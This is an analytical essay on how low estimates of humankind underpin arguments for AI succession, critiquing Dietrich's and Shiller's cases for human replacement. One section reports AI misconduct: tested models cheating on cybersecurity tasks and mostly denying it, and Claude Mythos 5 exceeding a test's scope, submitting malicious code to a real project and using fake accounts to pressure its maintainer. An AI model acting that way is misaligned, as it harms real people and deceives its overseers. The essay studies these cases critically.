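# Misanthropic premises in arguments about AI futures

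## What a misanthropic premise is

A misanthropic premise is a low opinion of humankind on which an argument depends. People debating artificial intelligence have to decide what AI systems should aim at, how much danger to humanity the benefits justify, and whether machines should one day replace humanity. Any of their answers can depend on a view of what people are worth. Often that view is unstated, and readers have to infer it.

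Take an invented argument. Humans do terrible things. Machines could do better. So machines should inherit the world. Many people would grant both premises, at least on a bad day, yet the conclusion does not follow from them. It needs at least five more:

1. The terrible things belong to humankind as a whole, and not just to certain people, governments or periods.
2. Humans will not reform, or not enough.
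3. Machines not only could do better but would, and in the respects that count.
4. Whoever does better has the stronger claim to the world.
5. No arrangement in which humans stay, with machines as helpers or neighbours, would be as good.

The first two are claims about people, and the third is a claim about machines. The fourth is a moral principle, so evidence about human cruelty would not establish it.

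### Misanthropy as a judgement

In *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd (2021) argues that misanthropy is at its core a systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind "as it has come to be". Hatred of humankind, the dictionary definition, is in his view only one form it can take. Because the condemnation is limited to the way people now live, a misanthrope in this sense needs no theory of human nature, and could agree with Rousseau that people were peaceable until civilisation corrupted them.

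Kidd takes the structure of this account from David Cooper's book *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018). A list of human vices is not enough for the verdict, because a critic can accept the list and blame the vices on a few monsters or on extreme conditions such as civil war. The misanthrope therefore has to show that the failings are both ubiquitous (found almost everywhere in human life) and entrenched (so deep in institutions and habits that a little moral effort would not remove them). These two conditions closely resemble the first two missing premises above.

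A misanthropic premise is a negative judgment of humanity as a whole, so someone can accept it and still admire particular people. Kidd quotes Jonathan Swift, who detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas.

Svoboda's *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy* (2022) distinguishes four attitudes called misanthropy: disliking people in general, hating them in the sense of wishing them ill, holding them in contempt as inferior to oneself, and judging that humanity is morally bad. Someone who makes only the judgement can still like other people, respect them and wish them well. Unlike the contemptuous misanthrope, they can also include themselves in it. Svoboda accepts the judgement, based on humanity's historical record and a principle that bad deeds weigh more than equally large good ones.

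This usage departs from ordinary speech, and Kidd, in *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy*, calls his own definition revisionary. Not all specialists accept it, and Daily Philosophy's *Misanthropes* notes that some still defend the view that misanthropy is hatred. The environmental philosopher Lisa Gerber defines it as mistrust, hatred and disgust of humankind. Svoboda points out that, on her definition, only a being with feelings can be misanthropic, never a theory. This is a serious drawback for studying arguments, because hatred is neither true nor false and so cannot serve as a premise. A judgement can, and readers can assess it without considering the writer's feelings, which are usually unknown and don't affect whether the argument works.

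### Five low estimates

Moral condemnation is one of several ways to think poorly of humankind. Five different such views recur in arguments about the future.

The *moral verdict* is the claim that humanity is morally bad, judged by what it does to people, animals or nature. Cooper, for example, holds that an honest look at how humans treat animals is enough to condemn our collective character.

The *welfare verdict* is the claim that human lives go badly, or much less well than they could. Kidd and Morgan (2023), in *Why Misanthropy?*, call the stronger version pessimism and distinguish it from misanthropy, since the world could be dreadful even if people were good. The welfare verdict, but not the moral one, would apply to a village of gentle people who all suffer from a painful hereditary disease, while a thriving city of slave traders would fit the moral verdict even if its free citizens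 lived very well. Schopenhauer thought both verdicts were true of humanity.

The *comparative verdict* is that other possible minds would hold more value than humans for the same resources. Suppose someone thinks that the energy and materials that support one person could run a thousand contented digital minds. If they also think that value adds up across minds, they may rank the thousand above the person, even while believing that the person is kind and happy.

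The *competence verdict* is that humans judge and govern too poorly to keep control. *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, Kidd's Daily Philosophy essay on technological plans to remake the species, quotes a Reddit user's version of it, "we're just apes that didn't evolve to make world-impacting decisions". The remark doesn't imply that humans are malicious, since people of excellent character can still be incompetent to make such decisions.

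The last is the *stepping-stone view*, on which humans matter mainly for what they bring about next. In the same essay, Kidd says transhumanists, who want technology to transform the human condition, hold that people should see themselves as the early stages of a higher form of life. He argues that much of transhumanism is misanthropic at its core. The stepping-stone view places humanity's worth in its role in history, though it can sound like praise because the role is a grand one. A daughter whose mother valued her mainly for the grandchildren she might produce would have grounds for complaint, even if her mother treated her very well.

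Strictly speaking, only the moral verdict is misanthropy. The other four lower the estimate of humankind in other respects, so calling them misanthropic stretches the word. They belong with it because any of the five can make the loss of human life or human control seem less serious in an argument. Keeping them separate also prevents a common mistake, in which a writer gives evidence for one and draws a conclusion that requires another. For example, wars and massacres support the moral verdict but don't show whether most people's lives are worth living.

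### The bridge premise

Even if one of these estimates is true, Kidd's survey of misanthropes in the history of philosophy gives a reason to think that it does not by itself settle what anyone should do. Kidd distinguishes four stances. Kant named two of them: the Enemy of Mankind, who wishes people harm, and the Fugitive from Mankind, who withdraws from them out of fear. Kidd adds the Activist and the Quietist. His Activist is Confucius, who saw moral decay everywhere and responded by teaching, reviving rituals and advising rulers. His Quietist is the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, who thought grand schemes of reform were part of the trouble and recommended a modest, inconspicuous life. All four stances start from a condemnation of humankind, but they lead respectively to violence, flight, reform and accommodation.

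An argument that moves from a low estimate of humans ("humans are bad, or worse than X") to a conclusion about how they may be treated ("humans may be risked, ruled or replaced") therefore needs a *bridge premise* to connect the two. In the invented argument, the fourth missing premise is the bridge. Each of the five estimates needs a somewhat different bridge, and each bridge looks sound in some everyday cases and wrong in others.

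| Estimate | A bridge it could use | A case where most people accept the bridge | A case where most people reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral verdict | Those who behave badly forfeit what they control | A court takes a child from a cruel guardian | A harsh farmer keeps his land even if his neighbour is kinder |
| Welfare verdict | Lives that go badly should give way to lives that go well | Prospective parents try not to pass on a painful disease | Nobody asks a chronically ill tenant to make room for a healthy one |
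| Comparative verdict | Resources should go wherever they yield the most value | A charity buys the medicine that saves the most lives for its money | A happy family has no claim on an unhappy family's house |
| Competence verdict | The best judge should have the final word | Passengers leave the flying to the pilot | A patient may refuse her doctor's advice |
| Stepping-stone view | A means may go once it has served its end | Builders take down the scaffolding | Grown children do not discard their parents |

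When people reject the bridge, it is usually because somebody already has a right to land, a home or her own body that does not depend on being the best candidate. *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends that thought to the human species. It defends a kind of territoriality, in which people may go on living and holding power even if someone "proved" that something else was "more optimal".

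A utilitarian has a serious reply. She holds that one ought to bring about the greatest total welfare, so rights of this sort matter to her only so far as they promote it. The step from the comparative verdict to replacement follows from her general theory and is not a hidden assumption, so a critic would have to argue against the theory. Writers without such a theory need to defend the step separately.

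### Equality between species

People often read a low opinion of humanity into claims that don't express one. For example, the claim that a pig's pain matters as much as equal pain in a human raises the moral standing of pigs without lowering that of humans. Svoboda makes this point about environmental philosophers, whom critics regularly accuse of misanthropy. He observes that one could believe humans are "morally wonderful creatures" and still accept that animals' interests sometimes take priority over human interests, while deeply regretting that no policy served everyone.

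The same holds for AI systems. Saying that a machine that could suffer would deserve protection is a claim about the machine. Denying that humans rank above all other beings doesn't insult humans either, since beings of equal rank can all have high value. The comparative verdict goes much further, because it requires that other minds hold *more* value for the same resources. Equality alone does not imply this. The verdict also needs claims about what those minds would feel or achieve, and how many resources they would need.

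*Speciesism*, the usual word in this dispute, means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the term in the 1970s, and Peter Singer made it widely known. *Science and Speciesism* traces criticism of speciesism to the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whichever species has them. The principle allows different treatment where interests differ, and a human usually has a richer set of interests than a mouse.

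Philosophers disagree about whether speciesism should be defined as wrong. Singer defined it as a prejudice or attitude of bias. Oscar Horta defines it as unjustified unfavourable consideration or treatment of those outside a given species. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) prefers a neutral definition, because the others rule out in advance that anyone could justify speciesism. A minority of ethicists, including Bernard Williams and Shelly Kagan, do try to justify it.

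The choice of definition affects arguments about AI. If speciesism is wrong by definition, then calling a preference for humanity speciesist assumes what is in dispute, that the preference is wrong. On the neutral definition, the label only describes the preference, and whoever uses it still has to show what is wrong with that preference. Someone who gave humans *less* weight merely for being human would also be a speciesist on this definition.

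### Going extinct and being extinct

Some of these arguments end with a world without people, so they require another distinction. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) separates going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the condition that follows. That condition is the same whether the process involves billions of violent deaths or people everywhere deciding to have no children.

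A thought experiment in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) shows why this matters. World A has 11 billion inhabitants and World B has 10 billion. An identical catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Three families of views differ on whether the catastrophe in World B is worse.

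On *equivalence views*, the two are equally bad. Extinction is bad only if the process is bad, and only to that extent, because nobody would be left to suffer from humanity's absence. If people died out by freely choosing childlessness, nothing bad would have happened. On *further-loss views*, the catastrophe in World B is much worse because it causes the same deaths and also prevents all the happiness, art and discovery of later generations. That loss is the same however gently humanity dies out, so the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. On *pro-extinctionist views*, the outcome in World B is better than the outcome in World A, because being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Kellis and Torres add that people with this view usually favour a voluntary route such as childlessness.

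Only the third family of views requires a negative judgment of human existence. The reasons that Kellis and Torres cite for this family, the damage humans do to the environment and the amount of human suffering in the world, are versions of the moral and the welfare verdict. Someone who holds an equivalence view can think very highly of people and want very badly to save them from a catastrophe, though the view may look cold.

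Artificial successors complicate this scheme. Kellis and Torres assume "final" extinction, in which humanity leaves no successors. If artificial minds took over and flourished, someone with a further-loss view might decide that little had been lost, as long as they did not care whether the happiness and discovery were human. Pro-extinctionists are similarly divided. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* contrasts pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no more creatures like us, with technologists who want our species to disappear and posthuman beings to replace it. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction would be a disaster, or that it would be welcome, while imagining quite different futures.

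### Where an estimate enters an argument about AI

A low estimate of humankind can enter an argument at three places. One is the *value target*, which is whatever an AI is built to promote or respect, such as human wishes, total welfare, or moral truth. An engineer who thinks that greed and cruelty run through human wishes has a reason to aim the system at something else. Another engineer might choose total welfare simply because people's wishes leave animals out.

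Another is *acceptable risk*. Suppose that a project will either bring a benefit worth B or, with probability p, destroy something worth L. On a simple expected-value calculation, the gamble is worth taking if p is below B/(B + L). If L is 99 times as large as B, the limit is 1 per cent. If L is halved, the limit rises to almost 2 per cent. Anyone who thinks that human lives go badly, or that machines would make up for their loss, will use a smaller L and so accept more danger, even though the calculation doesn't explicitly mention human worth.

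The remaining place is the *successor*, an artificial being or civilisation that takes humanity's place, with or without human consent. *AI successionism* is the view that AI should take over from humanity, even if humans then disappear. In a *handover*, which is more limited, people deliberately give AI final authority over society and live on under it. Arguments for a handover naturally rest on the competence verdict, while successionists tend to draw on the comparative verdict or the stepping-stone view.

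One argument may use more than one of these entrances. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports on a gathering of successionists who reason that AIs could become our moral superiors, that it is therefore wrong to align them with human values, and that we should hand them the world even if we go extinct. The second step concerns the value target and the third concerns the successor. As reported, the argument doesn't require a moral verdict on humankind, because AIs could be morally better than humans without humans being bad, just as saints are better than most decent people. It does require the premise that moral superiority would give AIs the right to inherit the world.

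## Eric Dietrich: machines without human vices

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University in New York, openly states the low opinion of humanity that other writers only imply. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), he writes that "Moral corruption infests our being". He argues that people should build intelligent machines and then bring about human extinction, and that no other outcome would be better for humanity or other living things. He first published a version of the argument in 2001 and returned to it in *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011).

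Dietrich's 2007 essay seems to be serious, even though one of its headings, "A Modest Proposal", borrows the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating the children of the poor. Dietrich answers objections at length, and the 2011 paper calls its conclusion one "born of good, old-fashioned rationality".

### The argument

Taken together, the two papers argue as follows:

1. Humans are destroying other species on the scale of a mass extinction.
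2. Humans also wrong each other, and much of this ordinary wrongdoing has its roots in evolution.
3. Education therefore cannot lift humanity past a certain moral limit.
4. Some human things are worth keeping, among them art, science and sympathy.
5. Machines could have these without the vices, because they would lack an evolutionary past like ours.
6. People have a moral duty to build such machines.
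7. Having built them, humans should "exit, stage left".

The first three steps make up the moral verdict. They also meet David Cooper's two conditions for misanthropy, that human failings are almost everywhere and are hard to remove. Dietrich leaves Hitler, Pol Pot and the September 11 terrorists out of his explanation because he wants to account for what ordinary people do. He then traces that behaviour to inherited dispositions, which would make it hard to remove.

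Dietrich doesn't think this verdict on humanity is enough for his conclusion, however. He says the damage to other species could support a moral case for human extinction, but that humankind "shouldn't just go extinct", since art and science would go too. He grants that these achievements used to justify our existence. In his view, that changed when AI became a real possibility, because something else could then carry them on. His case for human extinction therefore depends at least as much on what machines would be like as on what people are like.

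### The evidence against humankind

To support the first step, Dietrich reports biologists' forecasts that up to 20 per cent of living species could disappear within 30 years, and that a third of amphibians were at risk. He adds an estimate from E. O. Wilson's book *The Future of Life* (2002) that half of all species would be gone in a century if humans went on destroying the biosphere at the current rate. These figures measure different things. Species at risk have not yet been lost, and Wilson's estimate applies only if the destruction continues at the same rate.

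The forecasts also weaken the proposal. *Homo Sapiens 2.0* puts machines of human-level intelligence "many decades, if not centuries away". A fifth of all species, perhaps half, could vanish before these replacements arrived. Saving them would require getting humans to behave better in the meantime, which Dietrich considers hopeless.

For the second step, Dietrich gives examples of wrongdoing that he thinks evolution explains, including child abuse. Citing Margo Wilson and Martin Daly's book *Homicide*, he says the best predictor of whether someone will abuse or kill a child is whether the child has a stepfather. He compares this with langurs, monkeys whose new dominant males kill their predecessors' infants, and concludes that humans carry the same "evolutionary baggage".

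Something can be a good predictor of an event that is still rare. Suppose, to invent figures, that 1 in 100,000 children living with their genetic father is killed in a given year, against 50 in 100,000 of those living with a stepfather. Having a stepfather would then be an excellent predictor, because the relative risk is fifty times higher, but the absolute risk would be only 0.05 per cent, and 99,950 of the 100,000 stepchildren would not be killed. Abuse short of killing is more common, but the same distinction applies. We may learn something about causes from a high relative risk, but to judge stepfathers, let alone humankind, we need the absolute risk, which Dietrich does not give. And if all men inherit the disposition, a low absolute risk would show that nearly all of them control it.

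His evolutionary account of rape is more contested. Dietrich relies on Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer's *A Natural History of Rape* (2000) and rejects the view that rape is mainly about violence. He points out that most victims are between 16 and 22 and most perpetrators are young, and that rape occurs in every society and in many other species. He concludes that it is "either an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations for mating".

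An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped its bearers reproduce, while a by-product is a side effect of such traits. Reading and chess are also by-products of evolution in this sense, so we can infer little about how fixed a behaviour is from its being a by-product. The ages of victims and perpetrators don't settle which explanation is right. Dietrich puts the best reproductive years at about 19 to 24, which only partly overlaps with the ages of most victims. If opportunity were the explanation, we would also expect young victims and young perpetrators, since young people spend so much time with each other.

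Dietrich's list of ordinary wrongs, which runs from lying to murder, has a more general problem. He says that almost everyone has lied, cheated or stolen, and that not everyone has raped or murdered, though many have thought about it. A condemnation of humankind as a whole needs wrongs that are both grave and widespread, but the wrongs nearly everyone commits are mostly minor, and few people commit the gravest ones. The destruction of other species is a better candidate, because very many people contribute to it through what they buy and eat. Dietrich's first step therefore supports his verdict better than his second, although he spends far more time on the second.

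### From "evolved" to "cannot be corrected"

Even if Dietrich is right about the origins of human vice, it doesn't follow that people can't overcome it. Glasses correct short sight even though it is partly inherited, while many adults never lose a foreign accent, which is entirely learned.

*Homo Sapiens 2.0* itself contains some of the best evidence that people can improve. It opens with an account of moral progress built around what Dietrich calls the *Copernican turn*. Just as Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, a growing child learns that she is not the centre of it either. She realises that other people are real, with their own fears and hopes, and then that, since she matters, they matter too. Societies can change in the same way. Nations that openly embraced slavery came to see it as wrong, many people now recognise that racial and sexual discrimination are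 wrong, and societies that once only exploited nature now partly protect it.

Slavery is an especially awkward example for Dietrich, because he also holds that humans are genetically disposed to dislike members of other groups. He says that whole societies considered slavery perfectly decent 150 years ago and that every nation has since outlawed it. Human genes cannot have changed much in so short a time, so the change must have come mostly from argument, law and upbringing. Dietrich dismisses these remedies when he says that education and "correct" upbringing "pretty obviously" fail.

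Dietrich answers that moral progress is very slow and that slavery is still widespread in practice despite the laws against it. He admits that people can improve somewhat, but claims they can only go so far. That claim needs evidence of a limit, for instance that improvement has levelled off despite serious efforts to continue it. Dietrich offers evidence only that progress is slow and incomplete. He is more cautious on this point in the 2007 essay, where he says that moral teaching will either fail or require "draconian social measures" and invites anyone who disagrees to try it.

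Neither paper considers moral enhancement, which means altering people's dispositions directly with drugs or genetic changes. If evolved dispositions are the problem, that seems a more obvious thing to try than replacing humanity.

The remaining claim in the third step is that people find it hard to be good, partly because of evolution. This is plausible, but it is as good a reason to build courts and schools as to build successors.

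### From "no evolutionary past" to "no vices"

The fifth step has the same weakness in reverse. Dietrich argues that machines would not share human vices because those vices come from an evolutionary history that machines would not have. But vices could have other causes too, just as people who have never smoked can get lung cancer.

Current AI systems could acquire vices in at least two other ways. Developers first train language models on human writing, which includes plenty of lies and excuses. They then train them further by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Dietrich attributes human nastiness to evolution, which he says favours survival regardless of niceness. Similarly, training that rewards finished tasks can strengthen whatever behaviour finishes them, regardless of honesty, unless the developers find a way to reward honesty as well.

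There is now evidence for this worry. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, examined five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when the institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge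 to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported. The institute accepted part of the responsibility, saying that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, according to The Record.

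To find out why this had happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports signs of what they call "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the person it was targeting was simulated and part of the exercise. The invalid justifications they found all favoured continuing the task. The model also frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, it said that doing so would harm a real person. The researchers found similar, usually milder problems in other models, including some from another company. They suspect that training may favour models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps complete the task, but they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

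Dietrich predicts that moral machines would know that slavery is wrong "the minute they considered the concept". Mythos 5's answers suggest that such knowledge may be the easier part of being moral, because a model can judge an act correctly when asked about it and still perform it during a task. The Copernican turn begins with recognizing that others are genuine beings, and people have long made convenient mistakes about this with foreigners and animals. In this incident the model made a similar mistake when it treated a genuine person as a simulated one, which happened to remove an obstacle to its task.

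Dietrich could fairly reply that these are not the machines he had in mind. He imagines engineers who understand the algorithms of the human mind and remove some of the parts responsible for bad behaviour. His machines would also feel sympathy, whereas no one knows whether Mythos 5 feels anything, and a vice in the full sense may require a character that it does not have. Machines without vices may still be possible, but the incident shows that lacking an evolutionary past is not enough to guarantee that a machine has none.

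Developers may also be able to train such faults away. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. In the institute's simulations, newer Anthropic models attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5. They were also much more aware that someone might be testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much the models had really improved.

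Even the machines Dietrich describes might not be free of temptation. Dietrich expects consciousness to come "for free" with human-level intelligence, because humans are intelligent machines and are conscious, though he concedes that nobody understands the mechanism. Sympathy would then come from the Copernican turn, the inference from "I matter" to "others matter". To make that inference, a machine would have to care what happened to it, which would also give it a motive to put itself first, the source of much human vice.

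Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman argue in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2011) that a being must have longings of its own before it can sympathise with anyone else's. They add that any moral life involves hard choices because one cannot always be good to everyone at once, so even a machine with no vices would sometimes have to let somebody down.

### Would the machines feel awe?

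In the 2007 essay, Dietrich takes most seriously the objection that his machines might be good but dull. To keep them from dividing the world into favoured and despised groups, their makers would give them a purely scientific outlook. The machines would have this outlook from the start, whereas humans reached it through myth and mystery. They would never have seen the sun as a god, only as "a large fusion reaction". Without awe, they would have no urge to make art or do profound science, and would spend their time looking after the planet. Replacing humans with them would then have failed, because art and science were the things worth saving.

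Dietrich calls this a version of Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems. He questions whether science, awe, meaning and creativity are as closely connected as the objection assumes. He also observes that humans will face the same problem as their own science advances, whether or not they build successors.

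Dietrich's main reply is that the machines would have philosophy. They would be conscious and unable to explain why. They could see the world both from their own point of view and from no particular point of view, and would find it hard to reconcile the two. These problems have lasted so long that philosophers still treat Aristotle as a colleague, which biologists and physicists do not. He suggests that some of the machines would begin to wonder why the problems are so intractable, and that such "wondering can turn to wonder."

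This is a reasonable answer to the charge of dullness, though it shows only that the machines could feel awe. But Dietrich expects one of their puzzles to be whether morality depends on the results of actions or on the actions themselves. Machines that had not settled this would not know whether they may harm a few to benefit many, which would matter to the humans living beside them.

### From "better" to "should leave"

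Even if the machines turn out to be kind, creative and free of our vices, Dietrich still has to explain why humans should make way for them. He begins from a duty to become more moral, which he contrasts with mathematics and music, where nobody is obliged to improve. But a duty to improve oneself is not normally a duty to produce someone better. A man who ought to stop drinking does not fulfill that duty by raising a sober son. The move from improving ourselves to making way for better machines works only if the point of the duty is to reduce harm, no matter who reduces it. Dietrich can read the duty that way, since he says we must improve so as to harm as few living things as possible.

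On that reading, however, Dietrich needs to show that a world with only machines would contain less harm than a world with both machines and humans. He says only that once the machines exist, our continued existence will be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental".

The word "pointless" implies that people need a point. Dietrich calls human-level intelligence precious, "if not humankind", as though people were containers whose valuable contents could be moved to better ones. This stepping-stone view is much less well supported than his moral verdict. A woman who met a kinder man with all her brother's talents would not conclude that her brother had become unnecessary. Some things of value would also be lost in the transfer, since Dietrich admits that humans might not care much for the machines' art.

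"Detrimental" is the more serious charge, because humans might well go on harming animals and each other. But by hypothesis they would now live alongside machines that were wiser and better than they are, and that could protect the animals and restrain violent people. In their New Atlantis essay, Keiper and Schulman describe two familiar pictures of life with superior machines, in which people either devote themselves to art and contemplation or sink into idle consumption. They regard both as distortions of what people are, but humans would not obviously have to disappear in either case. Dietrich would need to show that the harm humans still did outweighed everything good in their lives, and he never counts their happiness. Derek Shiller does consider human welfare when he defends replacement on the ground that artificial creatures could have better lives.

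Dietrich also argues that extinction is coming anyway, noting that 99.9 per cent of all species that ever lived have died out. The 2011 paper presents the choice as leaving successors or leaving nothing, but humans could also build the machines and stay for as long as nature allows. Hardly anyone thinks that dying eventually is a reason to die at forty, and the same reasoning applies to a species.

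Dietrich remarks in passing that the machines would not kill us, because they would be our moral superiors. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If morality requires the end of humanity, moral superiors would presumably agree and would have to decide whether to enforce it. To rule out killing, Dietrich needs a right not to be killed that holds even when killing would bring about a better world, but people with such a right may also have a right to go on existing.

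That leaves a voluntary exit, perhaps by having no more children. Everyone alive would have to give up something most people want very much, for the sake of other species and machines. A species capable of that would have well exceeded the moral limit that was supposed to justify its exit. Dietrich could answer that one great sacrifice is easier than centuries of everyday decency. But the sacrifice would have to be nearly universal, since a few thousand dissenters could eventually repopulate the planet.

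## Derek Shiller: artificial creatures with better lives

In his 2017 *Bioethics* paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures, whose lives could be much better than human lives. Dietrich, by contrast, wants humans to make way for machines mainly because humans behave badly.

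Under Shiller's proposal, people could have artificial children in place of human ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. He says that the proposal does not justify forcing extinction on living people or involve anyone's suicide, and he does not claim that anyone should be stopped from having natural children. He leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by continuing to exist, and says only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

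In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) quotes Shiller on resources and extinction and calls his view pro-extinctionism, but doesn't mention that Shiller rules out force. The label is fair, since Shiller does think the world would be better without our species if something better took its place. But a reader who saw only the quotations might think he would get rid of people against their will.

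### Minds made to order

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, so that these minds could fall in love, write novels and feel "exquisite joy". He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices. He uses "vices" broadly, to cover cruelty and prejudice as well as ageing, illness, desires that can't be satisfied, and bad decisions made to pursue passing temptations. Like Dietrich, he traces these to evolution, which favoured our ancestors' survival over their well-being.

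The incident with Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt the words "comparatively easy", because training can introduce faults of its own. But consciousness is a more serious difficulty. If artificial creatures felt nothing, their lives would presumably contain no joy, and replacing humans with them would destroy what Shiller wants to increase.

Shiller defends the possibility of artificial consciousness only in a footnote. He argues that if engineers can reproduce what neurons do, they can build creatures that act as we do because of similar internal processes. We would then be under considerable pressure to think that these creatures had experiences like ours, just as we infer experiences in animals from their behaviour. This argument fits well with functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on its role in a system, not on what the system is made of. In later comments on the Effective Altruism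 Forum, however, Shiller says he is sceptical of functionalism about consciousness, though he knows of no better alternative.

Specialists disagree just as much. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes thirteen experts' ratings of thirteen approaches to consciousness. One expert gave "computational analogy" a 10 and "biological analogy" a 0, while another gave them a 0 and a 9. The second expert would presumably have little confidence that a machine that seemed happy was happy.

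### Choosing who will exist

Even if the artificial creatures are conscious and happy, it is hard to say who gains from the replacement. The human children who would otherwise have been born never exist, so they don't gain. The artificial creatures would not have existed without the replacement, so they are not better off than they would have been.

Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, a split-second delay at conception would probably have brought a different sperm cell to the egg, and so produced a different person. Large decisions therefore change who is born. Derek Parfit, who did much to make the problem famous, asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

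Adding the plausible thought that "what is bad must be bad for someone" creates a problem. In one of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, but the quality of life is much lower afterwards. If the community had conserved its resources, different couples would have had children at different times, and the people who suffer from the shortage would never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, the community's choice is not bad for any of them, yet nearly everyone thinks it is wrong.

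Many philosophers conclude that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular, and Shiller's argument depends on something like this claim. If only harms and benefits to particular individuals counted, nobody would have a reason to create happy machines for the machines' own sake.

### Harming and helping later generations

Shiller argues from two principles. Under the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, we should not improve our own well-being if doing so would harm future generations far more than it helps us. Under the *Future Beneficence Principle*, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. Both apply even when our choice affects who will exist.

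Most people accept a duty not to harm others, because otherwise they could not object to using up the planet. Shiller argues that they should also accept a duty to benefit others, because nobody can draw a clear line between the two.

Shiller is suspicious of the distinction one might draw between using up resources, which does harm, and failing to improve the future, which merely allows people to have worse lives. He thinks much of its appeal comes from the difference between intending a bad result and merely foreseeing it, and neither principle is about intentions.

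The non-identity problem makes it hard to say that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it. When a choice determines who exists, it doesn't lower any particular person's well-being. It determines whether one group exists at one level of well-being or a different group exists at another. A ban on lowering well-being can then only mean a ban on choosing the lower level, which is the same as a requirement to choose the higher one. Nor can we define harm as pushing the future below the path it was already on, since there may be no path that is independent of our choice.

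Shiller adds that nearly every large policy will have both good and bad effects on the distant future. If only the bad effects counted, we would have to reject policies that were excellent on the whole.

This last argument proves less than he needs, because a benefit can make up for a harm without giving anyone a reason to produce it. For example, the pleasures a child will probably have help justify conceiving her despite the pains she will certainly have, but few people think those pleasures oblige a couple to conceive.

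One can also accept both principles up to a point. *First, Do No Harm*, a paper on how parents should choose among possible children, suggests principles that do not demand the best, such as aiming for a life that is "good enough". Someone with this view could condemn the community that used up its resources, make sacrifices to bring later generations up to a decent level, and see no need to replace lives that were already decent. Shiller could reply that it would be strange to stop there if going further took little sacrifice. If a parent could easily spare a child years of illness, it would be a poor excuse to say that the child's life was already good enough. But the parent would be improving the life of a particular child, which does not happen when artificial creatures replace human ones.

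### The choice of a child

Shiller compares his proposal to Julian Savulescu's principle of *Procreative Beneficence*, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices in mind, such as avoiding a trait that would harm the child. Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours an artificial child if its life would go better. He considers it morally irrelevant that such a child would be made of silicon and would not come from its parents' bodies.

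The comparison is weaker than it looks because Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, state the principle for couples who have decided to have a child. A couple who pick one embryo over another still get what they wanted, but a couple who wanted a human baby and accept a machine may not. The principle also concerns which child to have, not how many, so it doesn't support preferring artificial creatures because the planet could hold more of them.

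Savulescu's principle is disputed. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accuses Savulescu of sliding from the claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children to the claim that they must try to produce the best child. Shiller is less open to this charge because he deliberately leaves the strength of his "should" vague. He also explains why he doesn't rely on Savulescu alone: the benefits of replacement would continue in every later generation, which gives us more reason to bring it about than we have when choosing a single child.

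From this he draws the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*, which holds that once people can design creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an island can support either 1,000 humans in each generation, with a lifetime welfare of 60 each, or 1,000 artificial creatures, with a lifetime welfare of 90 each. Replacing the humans would add 30 units of welfare per individual in every generation. We have to weigh this gain against the harm to the 1,000 people now living, who would have fewer children or none and would know that their kind was ending.

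How large a loss the gain could outweigh depends on how much weight we give to humans and artificial creatures who do not yet exist, and on how many generations we count.

| Weight given to those who do not yet exist | Cost per living person that one generation's gain would balance | Cost that ten generations' gains would balance |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 30 | 300 |
| One tenth | 3 | 30 |
| One hundredth | 0.3 | 3 |
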